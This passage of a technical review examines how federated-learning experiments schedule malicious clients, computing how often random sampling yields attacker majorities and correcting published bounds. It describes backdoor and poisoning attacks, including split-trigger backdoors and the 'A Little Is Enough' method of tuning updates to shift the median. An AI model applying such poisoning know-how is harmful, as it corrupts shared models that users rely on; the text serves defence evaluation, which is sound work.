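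In BackFed, Krum was the worst of the three classical rules against the single-shot attack and the best against the longer one. Dao and colleagues attribute the single-shot result to Krum's preference for updates with near neighbours, since the enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other. That explanation requires several attackers in the same round, which depends on the schedule. It also doesn't apply to every dataset, as Krum held the single-shot attack to 0.6% on handwritten characters.

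Krum's original guarantee does not cover the *FLIP* cohorts, so a failure there would not have contradicted the theorem. Zhang and colleagues' claim that all existing defences fail against the continuous attack is wrong for Krum on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits. Krum reduced the attack's success rate to 0.14% and kept an accuracy of 97.59% on clean images, compared with 1.93% and 96.62% for *FLIP*. The claim is fair for the photographs in CIFAR-10, where Krum's accuracy was only 40.29%, against 71.28% for *FLIP*, although the attack succeeded less often against Krum (18.79%) than against *FLIP* (22.90%).

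The schedule doesn't explain every result. FoolsGold stopped the single-shot attack almost completely in *FLIP* and not at all in BackFed, so differences in the attacks or in the code must also matter. BackFed also tested IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded every time against seven of the eight aggregation rules, including plain averaging and Krum, even though the attackers took part only when they were randomly sampled.

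### Attacks that depend on company

Some attacks need several malicious clients in the same round, which a fixed ratio in each round guarantees. In 2019, Chulin Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack, which divides the attacker's visual mark into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. After training, the complete mark activates the backdoor. Xie and colleagues found this more effective than giving every attacker the whole mark, but in their experiments the attackers joined the same rounds at a fixed frequency.

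Dao and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking with random sampling. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the divided mark succeeded 37.8% of the time and a whole mark with the same number of pixels 58.2%. They suggest that the pieces reinforce each other only when the attackers act together, and that scattered attackers produce inconsistent updates. When they restored conditions like those of the original experiments, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer, so the choice of schedule determined which attack looked more dangerous.

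Yoo and Kwak had already found the same problem with text. They gave each malicious client different trigger words and let one attacker join every ten rounds, the expected interval for one malicious client in 100. The model kept losing the backdoor between attacks. The distributed attack did even worse under random sampling. They pointed out that Xie and colleagues had let attackers join every round or every second round to see the attack's effect quickly. That saves computing time but removes most of the rounds without an attacker, when the model could lose the backdoor.

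Attackers may also adjust their updates to the exact number of attackers in the cohort. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences, gives the formula for one such attack, "A Little Is Enough". The attackers shift each parameter away from the honest average by z standard deviations, where z is small enough for the false values to pass as normal. They want some honest clients' values to be even further out on the same side, so that these clients and the attackers together form a majority and shift the median.

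The largest useful z depends on how many attackers are present:

- With four attackers in a cohort of ten, a majority of six requires two of the six honest clients. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a third of them lie more than 0.43 standard deviations above the average, so z can be 0.43.
- With three attackers, they need three of the seven honest clients, and z falls to 0.18.
- With two attackers, they need four of the eight honest clients. Half of all honest values lie above the average, so z is zero and the attack has no room at all.

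Fixing the ratio at four attackers in every ten clients lets the researcher calculate z once and gives the attack its best conditions short of a tie between malicious and honest clients. Under random sampling, the attackers would have to communicate in every round to count themselves before choosing z, and in many rounds they would be too few. The attack's measured strength at a fixed four in ten is therefore an upper estimate for rounds with four or fewer attackers, and it does not show how strong the attack is in rounds with more.

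### Rounds without an attacker

A fixed round ratio also puts attackers in every round, so experiments can't measure how often a defence raises false alarms when all clients are honest. This matters for defences that try to identify and discard malicious updates, because in a real system with few attackers, many rounds would include only honest clients.

Random sampling naturally produces cohorts with no attackers, and Dao and colleagues used them to measure how many honest updates each detector rejected. On FEMNIST, the rate was 39.3% for FLAME, a clustering defence, 25.6% for DeepSight, which inspects submitted models for signs of a backdoor, and 99.1% for BackdoorIndicator, which tests whether a client's model reacts to a task planted by the server. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator caught between 67% and 100% of attackers, depending on the attack, so it would look useful judged by detection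 rate alone.

The experiment's design guaranteed that Multi-Krum would have no false alarms in this test. Dao and colleagues assumed that the server knows the number of malicious updates in each round and discards exactly that many, so it discards none in a round without attackers. The assumption also helps in the other rounds, because the detector only has to determine which clients to remove, not how many. On CIFAR-10, it correctly identified more than 80% of the attackers in every attack, the best overall result among the detectors. On FEMNIST, it identified between 0.2% and 37% of them, even though it removed the right number of clients.

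A fixed ratio in each round gives the server the same information, but less obviously. If every cohort contains four attackers and the researcher sets q to 4, the server has the correct number in every round. A real server has one setting while the number of attackers varies, so an experiment that holds X constant at q doesn't measure the harm caused by that mismatch.

### What a survey of 50 defences found

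Small populations are the norm in this research. Khan and colleagues found that only 12 of the 50 defence papers they surveyed (24%) used the cross-device setting. The other 38 did not necessarily use full participation. The survey classifies *FLIP* as cross-silo, which Khan and colleagues define as having all clients participate, but *FLIP* selects only ten of its 100 clients per round. The survey therefore can't be used to work out exactly how many papers fixed the number of attackers.

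Khan and colleagues then tested plain averaging at a much larger scale. They trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with 342,477 users as clients, 50 clients per round and 1,500 rounds. The attackers calculated the honest clients' average update and pushed the model in the opposite direction. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack did serious damage. One passage of the paper reports that the attack had no effect on plain averaging when less than 5% of clients were malicious, but another gives the limit as 2%. Plain averaging therefore withstood a small share of attackers in this experiment, although Blanchard and colleagues had proved that it cannot tolerate even one.

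The theorem and the experiment are compatible because the theorem allows the attacker to send numbers of any size, whereas this attack uses a specific method. The experiment's result may not hold on other datasets, since Khan and colleagues note that an earlier study found some loss of accuracy on three others even with 0.01% of clients malicious. Still, the Stack Overflow test shows that a high fixed share of malicious clients can make a defence seem necessary when a smaller share using the same attack would do no harm.

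Two of the defences that Khan and colleagues examined are unsuited to random sampling from a large population, because they need clients that return often. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags the client as suspicious if the actual update differs. FedRecover uses stored updates to repair a model after an attack. In the Stack Overflow experiment, with 1,500 rounds of 50 clients, there are 75,000 places for more than 342,000 users. If the server draws clients uniformly, about 80% of them never take part and only about 2% take part more than once, so the server has almost no history to use. Experiments with full participation can't reveal this problem, because every client returns in every round.

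The re-evaluation also shows that factors other than the schedule can make papers disagree. With 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. About 30% of the surveyed papers used MNIST as their only dataset, and about 40% tested only simple attacks, such as sending random numbers. If two papers differ in dataset, attack and cohort selection, comparing their results can't show which of these caused the disagreement.

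### What a paper should report

A paper should report at least the total number of clients N, the cohort size n and the malicious share of all clients ρ, because "20% malicious" could refer to all clients or to one cohort. If the experiment fixes the ratio of malicious to honest clients in each round, the paper should also state how many different malicious clients fill the malicious places across rounds.

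The sampling rule needs the same precision, and the *FLIP* cohorts show that "randomly selected" is not enough. A paper needs to state whether the server draws all clients with equal probability, whether attackers can miss a round, when the attack starts and stops, and whether an attacker with only one chance enlarges its update.

Researchers who sample at random should also publish the number of attackers X in each round. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 setting, a typical window of 300 rounds would have about 99 rounds without an attacker, 122 with one, 60 with two and 18 with three or more. Publishing these counts with the defence's tolerance q lets readers see whether the number of attackers ever exceeded q. The order of the rounds is also worth publishing because backdoors fade, so three attacks just before the final measurement may look much more successful than three at the start.

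One run is too few when chance decides how often the attacker takes part. Yoo and Kwak repeated their main experiments five times on one dataset and ten times on the other, even though they used a regular schedule, which removed this source of variation. A paper that samples clients at random should report results for several random seeds and show the spread as well as the average, because attackers may have held a majority for a round in the worst run.

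The main argument for fixing the schedule was that it makes defences easier to compare. Random sampling need not make comparison harder, because a researcher can draw the list of cohorts once per seed and replay it for every defence. Each defence then faces the same attackers in the same rounds, while X still varies as it would in use. Tests with a fixed X are also useful, especially when run at several values on both sides of q, because they measure how a defence performs with a given number of attackers in the round. The paper should label that number as a round share so that readers don't mistake it for a share of all clients.

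## How often does random sampling select too many attackers?

The number of attackers in a random cohort, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, as Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2019. The same distribution describes the number of red balls in a handful drawn from a bag of red and white ones. A researcher who knows the total number of clients, the number of attackers among them and the cohort size can therefore calculate exactly how often X exceeds the tolerance q, without running a simulation.

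### Counting the possible cohorts

A server that draws n of N clients uniformly is equally likely to pick any group of n clients. The chance of exactly k attackers is therefore the number of groups that contain k attackers, divided by the number of all groups. Let C(a, c) stand for the number of ways to choose c items out of a. The k attackers can come from the b malicious clients in C(b, k) ways, and the other n − k places can go to honest clients in C(N − b, n − k) ways. Each choice of attackers can go with each choice of honest clients, so

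P(X = k) = C(b, k) · C(N − b, n − k) / C(N, n)

X can't be larger than b or n.

The *FLIP* cohorts make a good first case. With 40 malicious clients among 100, there are 91,390 ways to pick four attackers and 50,063,860 ways to pick six honest clients, which gives about 4.58 trillion groups with the *FLIP* make-up. There are about 17.3 trillion groups of ten altogether, so random sampling produces that make-up in 26.4% of rounds. The same calculation for the other values of k gives the whole distribution:

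| Attackers among ten clients | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds (%) | 0.4 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

About 37% of rounds contain three attackers or fewer. Another 21% are ties, and attackers hold a majority in 15%. Over 60 rounds, random sampling would produce about nine attacker majorities and twelve ties.

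If only four of the 100 clients are malicious, random sampling selects none of them in 65% of rounds, one in 30% and all four in about 0.005%.

The formula applies whether or not the same clients stay malicious throughout training. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker choose a new set of b clients to corrupt in each round. In its worked example, five of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 20 per round, so about 68% of rounds contain at least one attacker. This percentage would be the same with five permanent attackers, because the server samples clients without regard to who is malicious. The difference matters only for defences that use records of each client's earlier behaviour.

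*FedLNS* (2026), a defence for federated language models, keeps the latest signature of every client that the server has selected so far. This collection is itself a random sample, so the number of attackers in it also follows the hypergeometric distribution, with the number of different clients seen in place of n. With 40 malicious clients among 100, a collection of ten clients has a 36% chance of being at least half malicious. The chance is 3.3% for 50 clients and zero for more than 80, because 40 attackers cannot make up half of a collection that large.

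### Large populations

In a large population, drawing one client hardly changes the mix of those that remain. Each place in the cohort then goes to an attacker with probability ρ, almost independently of the other places, and the formula becomes the simpler binomial distribution:

P(X = k) ≈ C(n, k) · ρᵏ · (1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The result depends only on the attackers' share of the population and the cohort size, not on the population size N. The table gives the chance per round of each of three events. The last column uses Krum's original condition, which allows up to three attackers among 10 clients or eight among 20.

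| Population share ρ | Cohort n | Half or more malicious | More than half malicious | Too many for Krum's original guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.16% | 0.015% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.0007% | 0.00007% | 0.006% |
| 20% | 10 | 3.3% | 0.64% | 12% |
| 20% | 20 | 0.26% | 0.056% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 10 | 37% | 17% | 62% |
| 40% | 20 | 24% | 13% | 40% |

Doubling the cohort from ten to 20 makes rounds with half or more attackers about 230 times rarer when 10% of clients are malicious, and about 13 times rarer at 20%. At 40% it lowers their frequency only by a third. The reason lies in how far the round share typically strays from its average. Its standard deviation is roughly

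√(ρ(1 − ρ)/n)

as follows from the variance that Maric and Abbas give. At a population share of 20%, this is about 13 percentage points for ten clients and 9 for 20. Half the cohort is 30 points above the average, so the larger cohort moves the danger line from 2.4 standard deviations away to 3.4, where such results are much rarer. At 40%, the line is only 10 points above the average, which is less than one standard deviation for either cohort.

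Ties between honest and malicious clients make up a large part of the risk in small cohorts. When ten clients are sampled per round and 20% of the population is malicious, exactly five attackers appear about four times as often as six or more. A defence that needs an honest majority therefore lacks one in 3.3% of rounds, but counting only strict attacker majorities would give 0.64%.

The binomial figures are approximations. According to Allouah and colleagues, they differ from the exact probability of reaching any given number of attackers by at most (n − 1)/(N − 1) when n clients are sampled from N. For ten clients out of 100, the limit is about 9 percentage points, but the actual error is often much smaller. In the *FLIP* case, the binomial formula gives a 36.7% chance that at least half of the sampled clients are attackers, and the exact formula gives 36.1%.

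The binomial approximation can be badly wrong for very small probabilities, even when its error in percentage points is small. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20. The attackers can make up half the cohort only if the server selects all ten of them, which happens about once in 94 million rounds. The binomial formula gives once in 140,000 rounds, 670 times too often, because it ignores that each attacker drawn leaves fewer to draw. For a simulation with a hundred clients, researchers should use the exact formula, which any spreadsheet can evaluate.

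### When a larger cohort is riskier

A larger cohort doesn't always lower the risk, because attackers come in whole numbers. When 20% of a large population is malicious, attackers make up at least half of a nine-client cohort in 2.0% of rounds, a ten-client cohort in 3.3%, and an eleven-client cohort in 1.2%. The risk rises from nine clients to ten because five attackers are enough in both cases, and the larger cohort has one more place an attacker could fill. It falls at eleven clients because six attackers are then needed.

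Maric and Abbas studied cohorts that vary in size, as they might when satellites or phones lose their connection. In their simulation, 30 of 200 clients are malicious (15%), each client has the same small probability of taking part in a round, and the defence fails once attackers make up at least 33% of participants. When an average of 2% of clients take part, or four per round, attackers reach that limit in about 21% of the rounds that have any participants. The rate calculated from the formula agreed with the rate in 50,000 simulated rounds.

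Breaking that result down by cohort size shows how uneven the risk is:

| Clients taking part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers reach 33% | 15% | 28% | 39% | 11% | 16% | 22% | 7% |

The risk is highest with three clients because one attacker among three is 33.3% of the cohort, just above the limit. If the defence tolerated exactly a third, the overall figure would fall from 21% to about 12%. Maric and Abbas are therefore right that the risk doesn't rise steadily as participation falls. When only one client takes part, the chance that it is malicious equals the share of malicious clients in the population.

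They also tested how such rounds affect a model, using the median as the aggregation rule and attackers who reversed the direction of their updates. The squared distance between the model's parameters and the best ones fell below 0.001 when 30% of clients took part, but stayed near 0.01 when only 3% did. Maric and Abbas attribute the difference to rounds with too many attackers, which they say make up about 21% of the total. But that figure is for 2% participation and a limit of 33% attackers, while the median's limit is one half. At 3% participation, attackers supply half or more of the updates in only about 5% of rounds. A median of six updates is also noisier than a median of 60 even when every client is honest, so rounds with too many attackers probably explain only part of the gap.

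### From one round to a whole training run

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, so a rare event per round can become likely over the whole run. If the server draws each cohort independently and P is the chance of a bad round, the chance of avoiding one for T rounds is (1 − P) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one bad round is therefore

1 − (1 − P)ᵀ

With 20% malicious clients and cohorts of 20, P is 0.26%. The chance of at least one bad round in 500 is therefore 1 − 0.9974⁵⁰⁰, or about 73%. The next table shows the same calculation for the large populations considered above, with a round defined as bad if at least half the cohort is malicious.

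| Population share ρ | Cohort n | At least one bad round in 100 | At least one in 500 | Average number in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15% | 56% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 20% | 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 20% | 20 | 23% | 73% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 183 |
| 40% | 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 122 |

The average number of bad rounds is worth reporting next to the probability of at least one, because runs that are almost certain to have one can differ widely in how many they have. With cohorts of ten, a 500-round run is practically certain to include a bad round whether attackers make up 20% or 40% of the population. But the average is about 16 bad rounds at 20% and 183, more than a third of the run, at 40%. An attack whose effect fades between rounds would do far better at 40%.

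However, the number of bad rounds varies widely between runs. In the 73% case, about 27% of runs contain no bad round, 35% contain one and 37% contain two or more.

In the simplest example, from Allouah and colleagues, the server selects one client per round. The probability that it never selects a malicious client is (1 − ρ)ᵀ, where ρ is the fraction of clients that are malicious and T is the number of rounds. If 1% of clients are malicious and training lasts 500 rounds, this probability is about 0.7%.

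Otsuka and colleagues call a round in which attackers outnumber honest clients a "Byzantine majority round". The probability of at least one such round grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, T, at first and then levels off towards 100%, because the probability of having none shrinks exponentially. Otsuka and colleagues write that the probability of at least one "grows exponentially" with the number of rounds, but this wording is loose because no probability can grow exponentially for long.

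Maric and Abbas prove that whenever P is above zero, the chance of at least one bad round approaches 100% as training continues, but their theorem doesn't give the number of rounds this takes. With 10% malicious clients and cohorts of 20, it takes about 97,000 rounds for that chance to reach 50%. P can also be exactly zero in a small population. For example, if only ten clients are malicious, they can't make up half of a cohort of 25.

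The calculation also assumes that rounds are independent. Maric and Abbas note that satellite orbits, weather and schedules can make one cohort resemble the previous one. If each round still has the same chance P of being bad, the average number of bad rounds stays at T·P, but the bad rounds cluster, so more runs have none and some have many. Allouah and colleagues avoid this assumption with a cruder estimate, that the chance of at least one bad round is at most T·P. For 10% malicious clients and cohorts of 20, this still puts the risk below 0.4% over 500 rounds. At 20% malicious, the estimate is 130%, which doesn't limit the risk because no probability can exceed 100%.

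### A published bound that points the wrong way

Syros and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to argue against fixed ratios. They considered 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, with 20 selected per round, and concluded that attackers would be in the majority in about a third of rounds. The exact formula gives 10.2%. Attackers make up exactly half of the selected clients in another 11.9% of rounds, so they make up at least half in 22.1%.

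The estimate of a third comes from an inequality that reads as follows in the notation used here:

P(X ≥ n/2) ≥ 1 − (4ρ(1 − ρ))ⁿᐟ²

For ρ = 0.4 and n = 20, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.34. Setting ρ to zero shows that something is wrong. The right-hand side becomes 1, which would mean that attackers fill at least half of every cohort when there are no attackers.

Varying the cohort size provides another check on the formula. With ρ = 0.4, the printed bound rises from 18% for ten clients to 34% for 20 and 87% for 100. But a cohort of 100 is the whole population, in which the 40 attackers are always a minority. Syros and colleagues correctly write that attackers are less likely to dominate a larger cohort, which contradicts their formula.

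The expression (4ρ(1 − ρ))ⁿᐟ² is a standard one, known as a Chernoff bound, but for ρ below one half it is an upper limit:

P(X ≥ n/2) ≤ (4ρ(1 − ρ))ⁿᐟ²

For the binomial distribution, a short argument proves it:

1. Suppose the server fills the n places of the cohort one after another. Any particular sequence with k attackers in it has probability ρᵏ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.
2. In a sequence with exactly half attackers, this equals (ρ(1 − ρ))ⁿᐟ². Every further attacker replaces a factor 1 − ρ with the smaller factor ρ, so sequences with more attackers are even less likely.
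3. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences in total. Those with at least half attackers therefore have a combined probability of at most 2ⁿ(ρ(1 − ρ))ⁿᐟ², which equals (4ρ(1 − ρ))ⁿᐟ².

If ρ is above one half, ρ is the larger factor and the argument applies to the honest clients instead. The expression is then an upper bound on the probability that honest clients make up at least half the cohort, and subtracting it from 1 gives a valid lower bound on the probability that attackers are the majority. The inequality in *DROP* is therefore correct when most of the population is malicious, but Syros and colleagues seem to have applied it to a population in which attackers are the minority.

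In their example, the corrected bound shows only that attackers make up at least half the cohort in no more than 66% of rounds, while the actual figure is 22%. Allouah and colleagues prove the same upper bound for the exact hypergeometric distribution and add a lower bound. In a very large population with ρ = 0.4 and n = 20, the lower bound is about 10.5%, and the true value is 24%. With only 100 clients, the lower bound falls below zero and is useless. For small cohorts, it is better to add up the exact probabilities, which takes no more effort than evaluating a bound.

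The correction weakens the argument in *DROP* without overturning it. A majority in 10% of rounds still means about five majority rounds in every 50, more than enough to test a defence that assumes there are none. The frequency in the paper's own experiments depends on the dataset, because Syros and colleagues used different population and cohort sizes for each. If 40% of clients are malicious, attackers have a majority in about 7% of rounds on CIFAR-10, where the server selects 25 of 50 clients, and on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, where it selects 30 of 150. On EMNIST, where it selects 50 of 100, the figure is about 1%. At the paper's other setting, 20% malicious, X still varies between rounds, but a majority is impossible on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST because there aren't enough attackers to fill more than half the places.

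### Nine attackers or thirteen

In *FedVal*, a paper on a defence that scores each update with the server's own data, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) consider a system where 10% of all clients are malicious and each round has 30 clients. They conclude that if a defence can withstand up to 40% malicious clients in a round, attackers are very likely to exceed that limit at least once in 25,000 rounds.

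Exceeding 40% of 30 clients takes 13 attackers. The calculation in the paper's appendix starts at nine, which is 30%. (The printed formula starts its sum at zero, which would make every round a breach, but this is evidently a misprint.) The choice of threshold changes the answer completely:

| Attackers among 30 clients | Chance per round | Chance of at least one such round in 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
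| 9 or more (30%) | 0.20% | practically 100% |
| 12 or more (40%) | 0.0015% | 32% |
| 13 or more (above 40%) | 0.00023% | 5.6% |
| 15 or more (half) | 0.000004% | 0.09% |

The conclusion therefore holds for a defence that fails at nine attackers, but not for the one Valadi and colleagues describe. Nine or more attackers would be selected in about 50 of 25,000 rounds, with an even chance of this first happening within 350 rounds. A defence that really tolerates 12 attackers would most likely not be breached during the entire run.

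They argue that a defence has to withstand many more attackers than the population share suggests, because the number of attackers varies between cohorts, and this more general point still holds after the correction. The average cohort in this example contains three attackers, but a server that tolerated only three would face more than that in 35% of rounds. Raising the tolerance to eight would cut that to 0.20%, and each further increase would reduce it by a larger proportion than the last.

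### Cohorts of a thousand

Sun and colleagues say that a realistic system for mobile devices might have ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 of them selected per round. If an attacker controls 0.1% of ten million devices, or 10,000, a cohort of 1,000 contains one malicious device on average. About 37% of rounds contain none, 37% contain one, 18% contain two and 8% contain three or more.

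Random sampling will virtually never select a majority of attackers here. By the corrected Chernoff bound, the chance that attackers make up half the cohort is below 1 in 10¹¹⁹⁹. Even if the attacker controlled two million devices, or 20% of the population, the chance would be below 1 in 10⁹⁶. These figures assume that the server draws uniformly from all devices. Real systems only approximate this, but ordinary bad luck still could not produce a majority.

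At this cohort size, an experiment that fixes the ratio at four attackers for every ten clients would put 400 attackers in every round, whereas random sampling would select one on average.

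## What does it cost to keep attackers below the tolerated number?

A server can choose the cohort size n and the tolerance q, but not how many of its clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues calculated how large n must be for X to stay within q throughout a training run. With one client per round, a run of T rounds avoids attackers with probability (1 − ρ)ᵀ. A 99% chance of avoiding them for 500 rounds therefore requires that at most about one client in 50,000 be malicious.

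Larger cohorts can tolerate far more attackers, but they require more communication. Setting a high tolerance for attackers also makes the result less accurate, even in rounds without an attacker.

### The cohort size that keeps a run safe

Call a run safe if X is at most q in every one of its T rounds, and let p be the probability of a safe run that the operator wants. The argument has three steps:

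1. If q/n is larger than ρ, the chance that one cohort contains q or more attackers is at most e^(−n · D(q/n, ρ)).
2. The chance that this happens at least once in T rounds is at most T times as large.
3. The operator wants this chance to be no more than 1 − p. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(q/n, ρ).

The term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability lies from another:

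D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

β is the attackers' share of the population, and α is the largest share of attackers in a cohort that the defence can withstand. D is zero when β and α are equal and grows as they move apart. When D is large, a cohort with a share α of attackers is very unlikely to be drawn. With α = 1/2, the expression in step 1 equals (4ρ(1 − ρ))ⁿᐟ², the corrected Chernoff bound discussed earlier.

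The condition is awkward to use because n appears on both sides. Allouah and colleagues therefore prove that a suitable q below n/2 always exists if the cohort has at least

ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, ρ), rounded up, plus 2

clients. The factor 4 and the extra two clients make up for the fact that q has to be a whole number. For 500 rounds and p = 99%, the logarithm is ln(200,000), or about 12.2. If 10% of clients are malicious, D(1/2, ρ) is 0.511, the quotient is 23.9, and the cohort needs 26 clients.

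The next table repeats the calculation for other population shares. Its fourth column gives the smallest sufficient cohort, based on exact binomial probabilities for a large population. The last column gives approximately how many clients the formula adds if the run is ten times as long.

| Population share ρ | D(1/2, ρ) | Cohort from the formula | Smallest cohort by exact calculation | Added for ten times as many rounds |
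|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.511 | 26 | 17 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 57 | 39 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.087 | 143 | 97 | 26 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 601 | 413 | 113 |

Longer runs need only slightly larger cohorts, because cohort size grows with the logarithm of T. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% has the same small effect as training ten times as long. The attackers' share matters much more, since D shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches one half. Over 500 rounds, a server designed for 10% malicious clients has to collect 13,000 updates, while one designed for 40% needs about 300,000.

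If the formula gives more clients than the system has, the server has to use them all, as in the earlier example with 40 malicious clients among 100. An exact calculation for that population gives a lower number, but it is still 79 of the 100 clients in every round, compared with the ten in the example.

### Is the formula too cautious?

Allouah and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. In a large enough population, no choice of q below n/2 gives a safe run with probability p if the cohort is smaller than

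ln(T/(3(1 − p))) / (D(1/2, ρ) + 2) − 1

They therefore call their cohort size tight up to a constant factor. This is correct for a fixed population share, since both limits grow with the logarithm of T/(1 − p), but the constant can be very large. For 500 rounds and p = 99%, the lower limit is 2.9 clients when 10% of clients are malicious and 3.8 when 40% are. The limits therefore show only that a server facing 40% attackers needs between 4 and 601 clients. The exact calculation gives 413.

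The exact figures in the table are about a third lower than those from the formula. An operator can find them by trying one cohort size after another, though even sizes are worth checking separately because they allow ties. With 10% malicious clients, for example, 17 clients are enough to meet the 99% target, but 18 narrowly miss it.

Two of the same researchers later recommended this kind of search. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) study a system without a server, in which each node trains its own model and then combines it with those of a few randomly chosen peers. They write that their general formula, which resembles the one above, "can be quite constraining in practice", so they instead use the hypergeometric distribution to find a suitable q for each sample size and take the smallest sample for which q is a low enough share.

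The difference can be large. In one of their experiments, ten of 100 nodes were malicious, and each node consulted 15 peers in each of 200 rounds. The exact method gave q = 7, or 44% of the 16 models each node combines. For a 99% chance of a safe run, their general formula would have each node consult 476 peers, far more than the 100 nodes in the system, although the formula also aims for a share of attackers lower than one half.

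In their largest simulation, which had 100,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious, 30 peers per node were enough for 200 rounds. Each honest node draws its own sample every round, so the run contains about 18 million draws. By the binomial formula, the chance that attackers form a majority in at least one of them is still about 6%.

### Why larger cohorts bring diminishing returns

Even a safe run ends with an error that longer training can't remove. With sampled clients and a good aggregation rule, it is of the order of

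(q/n) · (σ²/K + G²)

Here σ² measures the noise from training on randomly picked examples, K is the number of training steps each client takes per round, and G² measures how much the honest clients' data differ, as before. More local steps reduce the noise without extra communication, provided the steps are small enough. They don't reduce the effect of differences between clients, so on uneven data the main thing the operator can adjust is the ratio q/n.

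A larger cohort lowers that ratio because the attackers' share varies less from round to round. It can't fall below ρ, however, and Allouah and colleagues identify a second threshold beyond which a larger cohort no longer improves the order of the error:

max(1/(1/2 − ρ)², 3/ρ) · ln(4T/(1 − p)), rounded up, plus 2

For 500 rounds and p = 99%, this gives 369 clients per round at a population share of 10%, 186 at 20%, 308 at 30% and 1,223 at 40%. The figure is higher at 10% than at 20% because the best achievable error is proportional to ρ, so a server with fewer attackers has to reduce q/n further to match it. If a fifth of 1,000 clients are malicious, sampling about a fifth of the clients per round is enough.

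"Order" is a loose standard here. If at least an eighth of clients are malicious, the proof uses only the fact that q/n is below one half, and therefore below 4ρ. Any cohort that passes the first threshold then has an error of the best order, so with 20% malicious clients, a cohort of 57 would qualify as well as one of 186. Below an eighth, the second threshold guarantees that q/n is at most 7/3 times ρ.

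The exact probabilities show the gains more clearly. The next table assumes a large population with 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and p = 99%. The last column is q/(n − 2q), and no rule can have a robustness coefficient κ below this value.

| Cohort n | Smallest safe q | q/n | Lower limit on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10 | 38% | 1.67 |
| 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.46 |
| 369 | 62 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 141 | 14% | 0.20 |
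| all clients | 10% of clients | 10% | 0.13 |

Increasing the cohort from 26 clients to 100 cuts the limit by almost three quarters. Increasing it from 369 to 1,000 cuts the limit by only about a fifth and takes nearly three times the communication. An operator that can support 100 clients therefore benefits substantially from using them instead of a cohort just large enough to be safe, but gains much less from using 1,000.

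### What the experiments tested

Allouah and colleagues looked for the minimum cohort size experimentally, using 150 FEMNIST clients, 30 of them malicious, and 500 rounds. They tried cohorts from 1 to 56 clients in steps of 5, set q just below half the cohort, and combined the updates with neighbour averaging followed by the trimmed mean. Training failed with fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives 57 for this share of malicious clients, so it again gave a larger cohort than training needed.

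The researchers decided in advance how much damage attackers do when they exceed the tolerance, so the result provides little evidence about that damage. In rounds with few enough attackers, the attackers reversed the direction of their updates. In rounds with too many, the researchers assumed that the attackers had taken control, so they set every parameter of the model to zero. A network of this kind can barely recover from that, since no information about the image reaches its output any more, so one such round was enough to ruin a run.

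The experiment mainly measured how often X exceeded q, which can also be calculated with the hypergeometric formula. With the published settings, X exceeds q at least once in about 88% of runs for cohorts of 16, 61% for 21, 6% for 26 and 2% for 31. The probability falls steeply between 21 and 26, while the reported limit lies between 26 and 31. If the code followed the published description, a failure at 26 would have been unlikely. The figure of 30 therefore depends on the particular draws, and another set of runs could easily have produced a lower one.

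In the next experiment, only 15 of the 150 clients were malicious, and the cohort size and tolerance were chosen using the theory. For 500 rounds on FEMNIST, it gave a cohort of 26 clients and a tolerance of 11 attackers. For 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, it gave a cohort of 29 and a tolerance of 13. The FEMNIST system therefore had to tolerate 42% malicious clients in a single round, even though only 10% of all clients were malicious and the average cohort contained 2.6 attackers.

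(The condition as printed gives tolerances of 12 and 14. The smaller values are still safe, because step 1 of the argument limits the chance of q or more attackers, while a breach takes more than q.)

An exact calculation for these 150 clients would have allowed a tolerance of nine attackers with the same cohort, or a tolerance of seven with a cohort of only 15. With 26 clients and a tolerance of 11, attackers would exceed the limit in about one run in 100,000. The tests against four known attacks therefore covered only conditions in which the guarantee holds.

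A last experiment varied the number of local steps from 5 to 35, and accuracy against the stronger attacks improved with more steps, as the error formula predicts. On FEMNIST, however, the experiment used 30 malicious clients and a cohort of 26. That cohort is less than half the size the formula gives for that share of malicious clients, and it is below the limit of 30 found in the first experiment.

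### The price in an ordinary round

The server must set its tolerance for the round with the most attackers, and it uses that same tolerance in every round. With 26 clients and q = 11, the trimmed mean averages only four values per coordinate, although about 23 of the clients are honest in a typical round. Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours first, as in these experiments, preserves more of the information in the honest clients' updates.

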